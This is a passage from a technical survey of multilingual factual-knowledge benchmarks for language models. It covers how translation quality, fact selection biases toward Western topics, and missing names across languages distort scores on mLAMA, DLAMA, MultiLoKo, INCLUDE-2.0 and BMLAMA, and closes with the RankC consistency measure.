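When the prompts said "money" instead of "capital", Llama 2 seemed 27 points better at naming the country for a given capital than the capital for a given country. Researchers have found this kind of lopsided knowledge in many models, which may complete "A is B" but fail on "B is A", and they call it the reversal curse. Here, most of the gap came from the translation. When whole sentences were translated, Llama 2 was six points better at naming the capital. The wrong word probably did more harm in one prompt because nothing in "the money of France is" suggests a city, while "Paris is the money of" can still lead to a country.

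The first relation supplies 453 of the Czech facts. If every fact counts equally, its 37-point rise accounts for 4.3 of the 9.1 points Czech gained overall. If every relation counts equally, it accounts for 2.5. Either way, one mistranslated word, rather than grammar, explains between a quarter and a half of the Czech gain.

### Grammar, hints and names

Google Translate also adds information. When a subject's name could be mistaken for an ordinary phrase, as with the film *The Pianist*, the translation may say that it is a film. Human translators do this for foreign readers, and translation scholars call it explicitation. Even an added pair of brackets sometimes made Llama 2 rank the right answer higher. The score on Google's translations therefore reflects grammar, word choice and these hints together.

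ChatGPT had to keep Wikidata's names and a uniform wording, so its sentences better show the effect of correct language without hints. Scores on them were higher than on the templates by 3.3 points in Russian, 3.6 in Czech and 0.4 in Ukrainian, but 5.4 points lower in Croatian. The average gain was about half a point, compared with five points for Google's sentences in the same four languages. Semenov and Sennrich suggest that hints are a likely reason for the difference, though Google was also free to use the most common phrasing. They didn't run the ChatGPT version in Vietnamese or Indonesian, so it is unclear how much of the large gains in those languages came from hints.

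In English, adding a hint to a prompt can raise scores even when the grammar is already correct. In *Dissecting Paraphrases*, Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) compared plain prompts such as "Paris is the capital of [blank]" with prompts that name the subject's type, such as "The city Paris is the capital of [blank]". On LAMA's T-REx facts, naming the type raised BERT's score from 27.9% to about 32% and RoBERTa's from 20.7% to 26.9%. A hint about the answer, as in "Paris is the capital of [blank], which is a country", raised BERT's score to 36.5%. The scores with hints are upper limits, because the researchers picked the hint for each prompt that made the right answer most probable. Still, naming the subject's type added four to six points, about as much as Google's translated sentences did in the Slavic languages.

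Semenov and Sennrich also tried to isolate the effect of verb gender. They took only sentences about the births and deaths of women, for which every template wrongly uses a masculine verb. Google's translations used the feminine verb 81–90% of the time and ChatGPT's 93–98%.

| Language | Filled templates | Google Translate | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 37.3% | 38.0% | 44.7% |
| Czech | 37.5% | 59.1% | 46.6% |
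| Ukrainian | 31.1% | 24.6% | 36.1% |
| Croatian | 54.5% | 51.5% | 48.5% |

Scores were higher with the correct verb in five of the eight comparisons and lower in three. The sets were small. The Croatian percentages are consistent with a set of 33 facts, and if so, each step between columns is a single answer. The test suggests that verb gender has a small effect at most.

The scoring may also favour fluent sentences. The researchers accepted the right answer in its inflected form, such as "Стокгольме", as well as its dictionary form, but they don't mention inflecting the wrong answers. If the wrong answers stayed in dictionary form, only the right answer would fit the grammar after "умерла в", and a model could pick it without knowing where Kovalevskaya died. Llama 2 ranked the inflected form six to nine places above the dictionary form on average. With Google's sentences, this advantage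 grew in Russian, Ukrainian and Croatian but shrank in Czech, so it can't explain the Czech gain.

Names had a separate effect. Wikidata's Russian labels for people put the surname first, while Google used the normal order. This difference accounted for one to six points, depending on the relation. Accepting all of Wikidata's aliases and the English name as correct raised the Russian template score from 51.2% to 57.0%, nearly as much as using Google's sentences had. With this looser marking, Google's sentences still scored higher than the templates in Russian, Czech and Ukrainian, and drew level in Croatian.

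No automatic measure of grammaticality was good enough to settle the question. Grammar checkers for Russian and Czech mostly caught spelling mistakes. Semenov and Sennrich had more success with a program that estimates translation quality, and report that its ratings rose along with Llama 2's scores. However, the published rating gains for the nine languages match the score gains to within 0.001, which suggests that the table contains the wrong numbers.

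### Why both results can be right

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Relative to the starting scores, correcting the templates raised mBERT's score by 7% in German and 15% in Hindi, while Google's sentences raised Llama 2's by 8% in Ukrainian, 14% in Russian and 16% in Czech. Vietnamese (30%) and Indonesian (44%) gained clearly more, as did Chinese, where the starting score was no better than chance. Spanish and Croatian didn't gain at all.

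The corrections also differed in kind. Native speakers fixed the wording of a template, but a corrected template still has one verb form for men and women and leaves names uninflected. Semenov and Sennrich replaced every sentence, which could change the verb, the endings, the names and the amount of information at once. Kassner and colleagues averaged over about 40 relations, so a single repair as large as the Czech one would have raised their average by less than a point.

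mLAMA's marking gives little credit for good grammar in any case. It accepts only the form of the name in the database. A correct Russian sentence makes "Стокгольме" more likely and "Стокгольм" less likely, so better grammar could even lower the score. In addition, Llama 2 has only the words before the answer to go on, while mBERT can use both sides of the blank, so a wrong word may do more harm to Llama 2. Neither study ran both models on both kinds of prompt, so this last explanation is a guess.

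### Languages that put the verb last

Cutting a sentence just before the answer works only if the relation comes before the answer. In Turkish, Hindi and Japanese, the verb normally follows the object, so the sentence about Kovalevskaya reads, word for word, "Sofya Kovalevskaya Stockholm-in died". Cutting it before "Stockholm" leaves the model with only her name. Semenov and Sennrich therefore left out relations whose templates don't end in the answer, and didn't test any verb-final languages.

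Fierro and colleagues show how much this rule removes. For the two text-continuing models, they kept only the mParaRel templates that end in the answer. Although mParaRel has many templates to choose from, this left 1,790 facts in Japanese, 1,444 in Korean and 2,278 in Turkish, compared with about 4,100 in English. Even to keep that many, they had to stop requiring that each fact be available in every language. mT5, which can use all the templates, had about 4,000 facts in each of these languages.

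Most languages allow the object at the end of a sentence, usually for emphasis, but a fluent speaker has to check that the result sounds natural. KLAR's question format, from Wang and colleagues, avoids this problem because the relation always comes first. Semenov and Sennrich considered showing a model the whole sentence with a gap and asking it what belongs there, but decided against it because a good score would then depend partly on how well the model follows instructions.

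Comparing full sentences, one per candidate, as Wiland and colleagues do in English, also works in other languages because the score includes the verb wherever it appears in the sentence. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), which introduced the BMLAMA benchmark, used this method for models that continue text. The method takes one run per candidate, so *Language Representation Projection* (2023) saved computing time by giving BLOOM only ten candidates, while mBERT chose from about 90 on average. A random guess is right 10% of the time with ten candidates and about 1% of the time with 90, so BLOOM's score on that test would look better than mBERT's even if both models had learned the same facts.

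### Sentences without Wikidata labels

Google Translate translates names along with the rest of a sentence. In principle, a researcher could use it to turn all 37,498 of mLAMA's English facts into Telugu without any Telugu labels, and to include languages that mLAMA had to drop. But Semenov and Sennrich translated only facts that mLAMA already had in each language, and took the wrong answers from the same data. A benchmark without labels would need another source for its answer lists and for the spellings it accepts.

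A benchmark made by translating whole sentences would also need a way to find the answer in each translation. Fierro and Søgaard translated templates instead because matching names to words in filled-in sentences proved hard. Semenov and Sennrich used language-analysis software that can recognise inflected names, and they discarded facts when Google's translation had moved the answer away from the end of the sentence.

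Translation systems also get names wrong. *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of *The Catcher in the Rye*, whose Italian title is *Il Giovane Holden*. Translated literally back into English, that becomes "The Young Holden", a book that doesn't exist. The paper's dataset has about 5,000 questions in each of ten languages about things whose names differ a lot between languages. The paper's own system, which looks up names in Wikidata and passes them to the translator, scored 62% higher than GPT-4 in relative terms. The questions were chosen to be hard, and most people's names don't need this help. But a translator that isn't given the established title of a book or film may produce a question about something that doesn't exist, and the model being tested then gets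 it wrong because of the translation.

Translating whole sentences can also give away the answer. *μ²-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about people in several languages, used a GPT model to translate a question about one man's greatest fear into Chinese. The Chinese version asked about his greatest fear of death, which revealed the answer. Reviewers caught the error by translating the Chinese back into English. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes another problem in multiple-choice tests. When a question is translated separately from its answers, its wording may fit the grammatical gender of only one of them. Benchmarks that translate templates and names separately, such as mLAMA, carry the same risk.

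*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) estimated how translation errors affect scores on five general tests that the translation service DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. In one French question, "wrong" in the moral sense had become "faux", which means factually false. Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6–8 points, after allowing for whether the model could answer the English original, but they had much less effect on the ranking of models. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on medical questions before and after experts had reviewed the machine translation. Results differed between the two versions, most of all in lower-resource languages, so better models have not removed the problem.

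The differences are similar in size for factual questions. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark in 31 languages, includes human and machine translations of the same questions. For ten of the 11 models tested, scores on the two versions differed by 2.4 to 5.8 points on average, and by as much as 22 points in a single language.

Smooth translations can also make a test too easy. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found that the accuracy of 25 models fell by 4.1 points from English to other languages on human translations, but by only 0.6 points on translations by a language model. The two groups contained different tasks and languages, so the researchers also gave the models identical questions in both versions, and concluded that the translation accounts for part of the loss. They suggest that a language model's translation stays close to the English wording, which is easier for other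 models than what a person would write. mLAMA's faulty templates overstated how much worse models do in Czech or Indonesian, and a benchmark that replaces them with such sentences could therefore understate it.

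## How DLAMA tested whether the choice of facts favours Western languages

Better translation doesn't change which facts a test contains. LAMA, mLAMA and X-FACTR all draw on T-REx, which includes a fact only if software finds it in the summary of an English Wikipedia article. In *DLAMA*, Keleg and Magdy of the University of Edinburgh tested whether this rule selects mostly facts about Western countries, and whether such facts make models look better in English than in other languages.

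### How Western the facts are

DLAMA examined the 26 relations that involve a person or a place. It counted a triple as Western if its subject or object belonged to one of 21 countries (the published list names only 20), which were the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the countries of western and south-western Europe. Western triples made up 57.1% of T-REx, 62.7% of X-FACTR and 63.6% of LAMA, while the listed countries have about a tenth of the world's population. The list leaves out Scandinavia, Poland and Greece, so a broader definition would give higher shares. But a triple needs only one Western name to count, so India's diplomatic relations with Germany are classed as a Western fact.

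Matching against English Wikipedia probably causes much of this, since a singer with an article only in the Arabic Wikipedia can't be the subject of a T-REx fact. Keleg and Magdy later collected facts directly from Wikidata, and T-REx contained 40% of the Western facts but only 18% of the Arab ones. The shares were 44% and 23% in a similar comparison with Asia, and 32% and 18% in one with South America. Across the three comparisons, Western facts were about twice as likely to be in T-REx.

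Keleg and Magdy suggest that LAMA's one-token rule made the skew worse, since English vocabularies keep names like "London" whole and split many foreign ones. Their figures for single relations support this only in part. From T-REx to LAMA, the Western share rose from 58% to 80% for the relation that places a town in its district or region, and from 17% to 59% for musical genre. But it fell from 82% to 47% for country of origin and from 46% to 15% for religion. If each of the 26 relations counts equally, the Western share is 62.7% in T-REx, 62.7% in X-FACTR and 61.9% in LAMA. So the one-token rule shifted the skew among relations but hardly changed the average. The overall figure for T-REx is lower mainly because, unlike LAMA and X-FACTR, it doesn't limit each relation to 1,000 facts, so a few huge relations dominate it. One of these links things to the country they are in, and 44% of its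 730,000 triples are Western.

### Christian or Christianity

LAMA's religion relation shows how a lopsided set of answers and an awkward template can distort a comparison between languages. mBERT usually scores higher in English than in other languages, but on this relation it scored 1.5% in English, 23.1% in Arabic, 30.1% in Korean and 54.6% in Russian.

The English template is "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion", which calls for an adjective such as "Christian", but the answer key has nouns, such as "Christianity" for Edward I of England. Typed querying limits the model to a list of permitted answers, which should have contained only the nouns. But seven facts in the English data have "Muslim", "Christian" or "Hindu" as their object by mistake, which put those adjectives on the list. mBERT mostly chose the adjectives, and these answers were marked wrong.

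Russian did well for a different reason. Islam is the answer to 53.7% of the English facts, so a program that always answered "Islam" would have scored about as well as mBERT did in Russian. Keleg and Magdy merged the adjectives with the nouns and looked at what mBERT answered most often in each language. The most common answer was Christianity in Armenian, Buddhism in Thai and Korean, and Hinduism in Tamil, much like its preference for Italy in Italian prompts. A model that leans towards Islam in Arabic will score well on this relation even if it has learned nothing about the people in it. The relation for people's native language has the same weakness in the other direction, since French is the right answer to 60% of its questions.

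### How DLAMA picks its facts

*DLAMA* queries Wikidata by country instead of using T-REx. For a relation such as place of birth, it retrieves people who are citizens of a given group of countries. The groups are the 22 members of the Arab League, 13 countries in East and Southeast Asia, 12 in South America, and the Western countries. It then ranks the results by the length of the subject's longest Wikipedia article in any of several languages (Arabic, English and French for the Arab countries). Many Wikidata statements have no reference, and Keleg and Magdy reasoned that people who write a long article probably care whether its facts are right. They preferred length to page views because a long article ranks high even if few people visit it.

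The program keeps up to 1,000 facts per relation for each group and looks up every other correct answer, so that both nationalities of a person who has two are accepted. It also accepts broader answers. For example, Wikidata gives Donald Trump's place of birth as Jamaica Hospital Medical Center, and DLAMA also accepts Queens, New York City, New York and the United States. Finally, it drops any fact that doesn't have labels in all the languages tested. Each set needs labels in only two languages, so this step removes fewer facts than it would in a benchmark covering dozens of languages.

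DLAMA has three sets of facts, with 78,259 facts in total. Each set combines Western facts with facts from another region. The Arab set has labels in English and Arabic, the Asian set in English and Korean, and the South American set in English and Spanish. DLAMA uses mLAMA's prompt templates and, like mLAMA, has the model choose its answer from a list.

### Arab, Asian and Western facts

The table gives P@1 in per cent for mBERT and for models trained on a single language.

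| Set | Model | Prompts | Regional facts | Western facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab–West | arBERT (Arabic only) | Arabic | 33.6 | 23.0 |
| | BERT (English only) | English | 27.5 | 31.3 |
| | mBERT | Arabic | 13.7 | 15.1 |
| | mBERT | English | 21.2 | 37.7 |
| Asia–West | KyKim (Korean only) | Korean | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| | BERT (English only) | English | 38.3 | 31.9 |
| | mBERT | Korean | 16.4 | 28.5 |
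| | mBERT | English | 33.0 | 39.9 |

The choice of facts affected whether the Arabic or the English model scored higher. On mLAMA's Arabic facts, English BERT scored 37.9% and arBERT 24.4%. On DLAMA's Arab facts, arBERT scored 33.6% and English BERT 27.5%.

For mBERT the effect is less straightforward. It scored higher on Western facts than on Arab or Asian ones, whichever language the prompts were in. Its relative P@1 in Arabic was 0.40 on Western facts and 0.65 on Arab facts, but the ratio rose because its English score fell from 37.7% to 21.2%. Its Arabic score was also slightly lower on Arab facts. In Korean, relative P@1 fell from 0.71 on Western facts to 0.50 on Asian ones. Replacing the Western facts doesn't remove mBERT's advantage in English, which still had the higher score on every set of facts.

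The averages also cover different mixes of relations for Arab and Western facts. Wikidata supplied 3,468 Western facts about musical genres, twin cities, record labels and broadcasters but only 812 Arab ones, and English BERT scored at most 11% on each of these relations. On the ten other relations that have 1,000 facts on each side, arBERT's lead on Arab facts shrinks from 10.6 points to 7.6, and English BERT's lead on Western facts grows from 3.8 points to 9.9.

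Part of the remaining gap comes from guessing. Two of the ten relations cover the language a person speaks and the original language of a film or book, and the answer for an Arab subject is usually Arabic. arBERT answered "Arabic" for 30.8% of the Western works, and English BERT answered "English" for 44.6% of the Arab ones. Without these two relations, arBERT leads on Arab facts by 2.8 points and English BERT leads on Western facts by 5.2. Each model still does better on facts from its own part of the world, but by much less than in the table.

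English BERT's good result on Asian facts has a similar cause. To complete "[X] was created in [Y]", it tended to answer "Japan" whatever the subject was. Most of the Asian works in that relation do come from Japan, so it scored 79.7% on them and 4.3% on the Western works. Without that relation, its lead on Asian facts falls from 6.4 points to about one. Keleg and Magdy argue for their design on the same grounds, since a model with a fixed preference can score well on one region's facts, but its results on the other region's facts will reveal the preference.

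The Spanish model, BETO, was an exception, scoring higher on Western facts (26.5%) than on South American ones (16.0%). This comparison counts Spain as Western, so both sets of facts include Spanish-speaking countries. South American names are also hard to tell from Spanish ones, and English BERT gave Madrid as the place of birth or death for more than half of the South Americans.

DLAMA keeps mLAMA's templates so that its results are comparable, which means it also keeps their mistakes. The template "[X] plays [Y]" is meant for musicians, but the Arabic version uses the verb for playing a game, and the Korean and Spanish versions use verbs for playing back a recording. arBERT scored 0.3% or less on musicians' instruments for both regions, while English BERT reached 27.7% for Western musicians. Low scores on such a relation are at least as much evidence about the template as about the model.

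### The limits of querying by country

Keleg and Magdy acknowledge that DLAMA can be only as diverse as Wikidata. The missing Arab facts about genres and twin cities show this, because the program ran the same query for both groups of countries. DLAMA also uses only relations from mLAMA, so it has no questions about regionally important things that the English test left out. Requiring labels in both languages may also remove some local subjects. Nobody checked the facts by hand, and Wikidata's statements about places in conflict may reflect the views of whoever entered them.

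Countries are also a rough stand-in for cultures. DLAMA puts Morocco and Iraq in one group, and Mongolia and Indonesia in another. Keleg and Magdy accept this simplification because they consider the differences within each group smaller than those between the group and the West.

### When the right answer depends on the country

*GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) instead asked the same question about several countries where the answers differ. For example, the bride's dress is usually white at a traditional American wedding and red at a Chinese one. People from the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya suggested 16 such topics, including staple foods and which side of a car the driver sits on. The researchers wrote the prompts in English and translated them into Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili with Google Translate, and people who knew the languages corrected the translations.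 This gave 3,125 prompts.

The scoring corrects for answers that a model prefers regardless of the country:

$$s_e = l_e - l'_e$$

Here $l_e$ is the average log-probability of answer *e* in the full prompt, and $l'_e$ is the same average for a prompt that doesn't mention a country. If "knives" is just as likely after "People usually eat food with" as after "In China, people usually eat food with", it scores zero. "Chopsticks" should then score higher, even if the model generally gives it a lower probability.

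Eleven multilingual models mostly scored between 30% and 40%, 2 to 15 points better than guessing. When the researchers removed the country from the prompts, most models' answers tended to fit India and matched American customs less well. The researchers conclude that the models have no built-in preference for American knowledge. A country's own language usually wasn't the best one for asking about that country. English worked best for questions about China and India, and Persian for questions about the United States with all 11 models.

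Yin and colleagues think this happens because people leave out what their readers already know. Indians writing for other Indians have no reason to mention which side the driver sits on, while a foreigner might. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. "Rice", "staple food" and "China" occur together 25 times in the English Wikipedia and three times in the Chinese one, which is about the same rate given the sizes of the two editions. The test is also small, with about 25 different questions per country, each worded five ways. A quirk in the Persian prompts could explain why so many models did best in Persian on questions about American customs.

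Still, the results are compatible with DLAMA's. arBERT was trained on Arabic text, so it could have learned facts about Arab countries only from Arabic. A multilingual model is also trained on English text about those countries, and mBERT got more of these facts right in English than in Arabic.

### Questions written in 31 languages

Newer benchmarks start from local sources instead of English ones. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev of Meta took the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (local, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (global, such as YouTube), and topics rated above 3 were discarded. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language. Professionals translated the non-English questions into English, and the English questions into the 30 other languages.

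The researchers can ask the same question about a Bengali radio station in Bengali and in English. They call the difference between the two scores the mother tongue effect. If a model does better in English, it has the knowledge but struggles with Bengali. If it does better in Bengali, it has learned something in Bengali that it can't fully use in English.

On average the best models did better in the local language, by 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Hindi was an exception, with better scores in English. Bengali ranked 26th of the 31 languages by average score when the questions were in the original language and fourth when they were in English, so Bengali itself seems to have been the main obstacle. Of the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it answered fewer than half correctly in both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet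 scored 24 points higher in the local language, but that gap came from a marking error. The program couldn't read the way the model phrased its English answers, so it scored under 5% in English.

No model did well overall. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average, 34.4%, with a gap of 35 points between its best and worst languages. GPT-4o averaged 34.0% with a gap of 49 points.

The translated English questions directly test Keleg and Magdy's suspicion, because they show what a model would have scored in each language if the benchmark had started from English. For individual languages, this score differed by as much as 22 points from the score on local questions. The differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out on average, and the ranking of the 11 models didn't change. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions are reasonable for comparing models but poor for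 deciding which languages a developer should work on.

A later comparison suggests that even the first part of this advice has limits. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models by a machine-translated version of MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, and by tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, was as high as 0.89 for tests that cover similar school subjects, but 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. Ignoring ties, 0.89 means that the two tests put about 94% of model pairs in the same order, and 0.51 means about 75%. The models ranged from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank a tiny model below a huge one, so 75% is weak agreement.

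Thellmann and colleagues checked whether a model's score on the translated benchmark helped predict its score on local ones, after accounting for its size and how well it reads the language. It did for Swedish entrance and licensing exams, but not significantly for the questions about Sweden. Those questions are also the only set in which models write their own answers, so the format may be part of the reason.

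*MSQA* focuses more on local knowledge, with 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from sources in 11 languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.7, GPT-5.5 55.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 49.0 on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Claude scored low mainly because it declined to answer 39% of the questions. Each question exists only in its original language, so a wrong answer in Thai could come from weak Thai or from not having learned the fact.

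### INCLUDE-2.0

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, tried to separate those two causes on a much larger scale. They collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions from school exams, professional tests and driving tests in 91 languages and 86 countries, including 32 African languages. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English and sorted the questions into four types:

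- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics.
- Region-conditional questions have answers that vary by country, such as the speed limit or the voting age.
- Region-anchored questions concern one place but have widely documented answers, such as a capital city.
- Region-embedded questions concern things that people mostly write about locally, such as folk instruments or regional dishes.

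Two people labelled 100 of the questions by hand, and GPT-5.5's labels matched each person's about 80% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first in the original language and then in English, and guessing would score 25%.

| Model | All four types | Agnostic | Anchored | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 / 71.2 | 81.1 / 75.5 | 86.4 / 81.7 | 75.2 / 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 / 71.3 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 86.1 / 82.5 | 72.5 / 63.4 |
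| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 / 70.2 | 77.0 / 76.0 | 83.3 / 82.2 | 67.0 / 60.8 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 67.3 / 64.7 | 70.9 / 72.1 | 80.0 / 77.9 | 57.0 / 51.0 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 58.6 / 62.0 | 64.3 / 71.6 | 62.7 / 72.6 | 43.1 / 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.7 / 47.0 | 37.5 / 53.8 | 38.4 / 57.6 | 29.5 / 35.4 |

Every model did worse on embedded than on anchored facts, by about 14 points on average. The strongest models did better in the original language, while most smaller ones did better in English.

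The agnostic questions serve as a control, because a model that can answer a physics question in English but not in Telugu is probably having trouble with Telugu. The researchers took the questions that a model got right in English and counted how many it got wrong in the original language. Of these, Llama 3.1-8B missed 57.5% of the regional questions and 54.2% of the agnostic ones. Weak language skills don't explain the 3.3-point difference. That difference was at most 5.8 points for any model, so when a model knows a regional fact in English but misses it in the original language, the cause is usually weak skill in that language.

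The same control can be applied to the strong models' advantage in the original language. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 11.9 points on embedded questions by answering in the original language, but it also gained 5.6 points on agnostic ones, where local knowledge shouldn't matter. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves about 6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 6 for GPT-5.5 and 5 for Claude Opus 4.7. The gain on agnostic questions could come from errors in the English versions, which nobody fully checked, or from exam papers in the training data. Some of the remaining points may also come from translation, because an eighth of the benchmark is about language and linguistics, and a question about Basque grammar may make little sense in English.

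In both languages, 23 models taken together did no better than guessing on 13.6% of the anchored and embedded questions, and on 34% of those from Ghana and 30% of those from Nigeria. Romanou and colleagues think the models never learned these facts. But the models did significantly worse than guessing on about half of these Ghanaian questions, which ignorance alone wouldn't cause. Either the models have learned the same wrong answers or the answer key is wrong. The Galician results also look suspicious, because the best model scored only 31.7% in Galician, which is closely related to Portuguese, but 94.8% in Turkish.

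Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average in the original languages but was the best model in only 55 of the 91. Results can also differ between countries that share a language. The benchmark has Spanish questions from 20 countries, and on regional questions, scores were 2.3 points higher in Spanish than in English for Costa Rica but 4.4 points lower for Panama.

### The same question in every language

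INCLUDE-2.0 can't show whether a model knows more in Turkish than in Galician. Each country's questions come from its own exams, which differ in subject and difficulty, so Romanou and colleagues ask users not to compare languages or countries. The same caution applies to their figures for Ghana and Nigeria, where the exams may be harder. MultiLoKo's local questions have this problem too. Tagalog came second of the 31 languages, ahead of many with far more training text, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its question writers set easier questions.

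A translated set avoids this because it has the same question in every language. Researchers who need matching questions still use translated sets, even when local questions are available. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) examines cases where a model answers a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. It uses only the MultiLoKo questions originally written in English, because people translated those into all the other languages. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) does the same, since its method needs each question in up to five languages and MultiLoKo's other questions exist only in their original language and English.

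The translations don't have to start from English. Both studies also use ECLeKTic, a set of 383 questions about local knowledge that come from 12 languages and were machine-translated into the others, then checked. This allows comparison between languages without taking every fact from an English source. But the translations need names in all 12 languages for people and places that may be known in only one, and those names are the most likely to be missing from Wikidata.

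## What BMLAMA keeps when every language must have every fact

A benchmark can ask the same questions in every language only if every name in those questions exists in every language. X-FACTR and mLAMA don't meet this condition, so a low score in one language may only mean that the facts tested in it are harder. Relative P@1 corrects for this in comparisons with English, but not in comparisons between other languages, such as Thai and Hindi, because each ratio comes from a different set of facts. X-FACTR's measure of how often correct answers overlap has the same limit, since Jiang and colleagues calculated it for each pair of languages on the facts that the pair shared.

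*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) introduced BMLAMA, or Balanced Multilingual LAMA. The benchmark keeps a question from X-FACTR or mLAMA only if the question and all the answers offered with it exist in every language, and drops the rest.

### Which facts are left

BMLAMA has two versions, one with 6,792 questions in 17 languages and one with 3,070 questions in the 53 languages of mLAMA. The 53-language version is about 8% of the size of mLAMA's English set, which had 37,498 facts. It covers 30 relations, compared with 41 in the 17-language version.

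The loss comes from the languages' combined gaps rather than from any single language. Every language in mLAMA has names for at least 20% of the facts, or about 7,500, which is more than twice the number that survived. The languages lack names for partly different facts, so requiring names in each one excludes some facts that the others cover. But the gaps also overlap a great deal. If they were independent, with an average coverage of 43%, we would expect no facts to have names in all 53 languages.

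The surviving facts therefore involve things that have names in Latin, Welsh and Cebuano as well as in English, probably mostly countries, large cities, big companies and very famous people. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza acknowledge that the facts are likely to be more relevant to the Western world, a bias BMLAMA inherits from its sources. Requiring every fact in every language could strengthen this bias, since a singer known only in West Africa won't have a name in 53 languages, but they don't report the share of Western facts before and after applying this requirement.

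The number of facts left depends as much on which languages are included as on how many. The 17 languages include Catalan, Persian and Ukrainian but none of X-FACTR's smaller ones, such as Swahili, Yoruba or Ilocano. The test can't have more facts than its worst-covered language. Few people in Wikidata have a Swahili label, so adding Swahili would probably have removed many more facts.

The wrong answers also need names in every language. A question has about ten possible answers on average, far fewer than in mLAMA. For "Steve Jobs worked for", the choices are Apple, Nintendo, Google, WWE, Alexandria, Germany, Yahoo, Berlin, BBC and Microsoft. Three of these are places, which a model can rule out without having learned anything about Jobs.

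### Four ways to handle missing names

Deleting facts is one of four common ways to deal with missing names. The invented figures below show how much the choice can matter. A benchmark has 1,000 facts, all with English names, and a researcher tests one model in English and in languages A and B. The table gives the number of right answers. Where names are missing, brackets show the number the model would have got right if the names had existed, which the researcher can't observe.

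| Invented facts | Number | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known worldwide | 200 | 180 | 160 | 140 |
| About A's country | 300 | 90 | 180 | (30) |
| About B's country | 100 | 30 | (10) | 60 |
| Others | 400 | 80 | (40) | (20) |

If the researcher keeps the uneven sets, as X-FACTR does, the model scores 38% in English (380 of 1,000), 68% in A (340 of 500) and 67% in B (200 of 300). English scores lowest because it is the only language tested on every fact, while A and B are tested only on facts known worldwide and facts about their own countries. Uneven sets raise a language's score when it lacks names for the hard facts.

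mLAMA compares each language with English on the facts they share. On that comparison, A gets 340 answers right to English's 270, a ratio of 1.26, and B gets 200 right to English's 210, a ratio of 0.95. Each ratio is a fair comparison with English, but A's covers 300 facts about its own country and B's only 100, so the ratios can't be used to rank A against B. They also leave out every fact that lacks a name in the language being compared.

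BMLAMA's rule keeps only the 200 facts that have names in all three languages. The model then scores 90% in English, 80% in A and 70% in B, and the researcher can compare these scores directly. But the rule drops all the local facts, including the 300 on which the model did twice as well in A as in English. The result favours English and applies only to things known worldwide.

Filling the gaps by translation lets the researcher use all 1,000 facts. If every added name is good, the scores are 38% in English, 39% in A and 25% in B. English needs no added names, so bad ones can only lower the other languages' scores. If half of A's additions were unusable, its score would drop to 36.5%, below English again.

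Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MuBench*, filled BMLAMA's gaps by having GPT-4o translate the questions into 61 languages. GPT-4o then translated them back into English, rated how well the meaning had survived, and redid the translations with low ratings. If a question still failed in one language, the researchers deleted it in all of them. This left 369,721 of 413,831 entries, or 6,061 questions per language, about twice as many as in the 53-language version of BMLAMA.

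Human raters checked samples of GPT-4o's translations in 15 languages, drawn from all the tests in MuBench. They rated the translations higher than GPT-4o had in every language except Japanese, where they rated them lower than GPT-4o had and gave their lowest marks. GPT-4o also got the highest score on the test, 66.9%, perhaps partly because it had chosen the names itself.

### How RankC works

When every language has the same questions, researchers can compare a model's answers as well as its scores. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, point out that a model could score 60% in two languages and fail on completely different questions in each. It would then answer only a fifth of the questions the same way in both languages.

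Qi, Fernández and Bisazza proposed a measure called RankC (ranking-based consistency). X-FACTR's overlap measure counts only right answers, while RankC also gives credit when a model makes the same mistake in both languages. For each question *q*, the model ranks the $N$ possible answers in language $\ell$ and again in language $\ell'$. RankC compares the two rankings and averages over all questions $Q$:

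$$\text{RankC}(\ell,\ell') = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,O_j(q), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

Here $O_j(q)$ is the share of the top *j* answers in one language that are also among the top *j* in the other. The weights $w_j$ add up to 1, and each is about 2.7 times the next, so the top of the ranking matters most. With three possible answers, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

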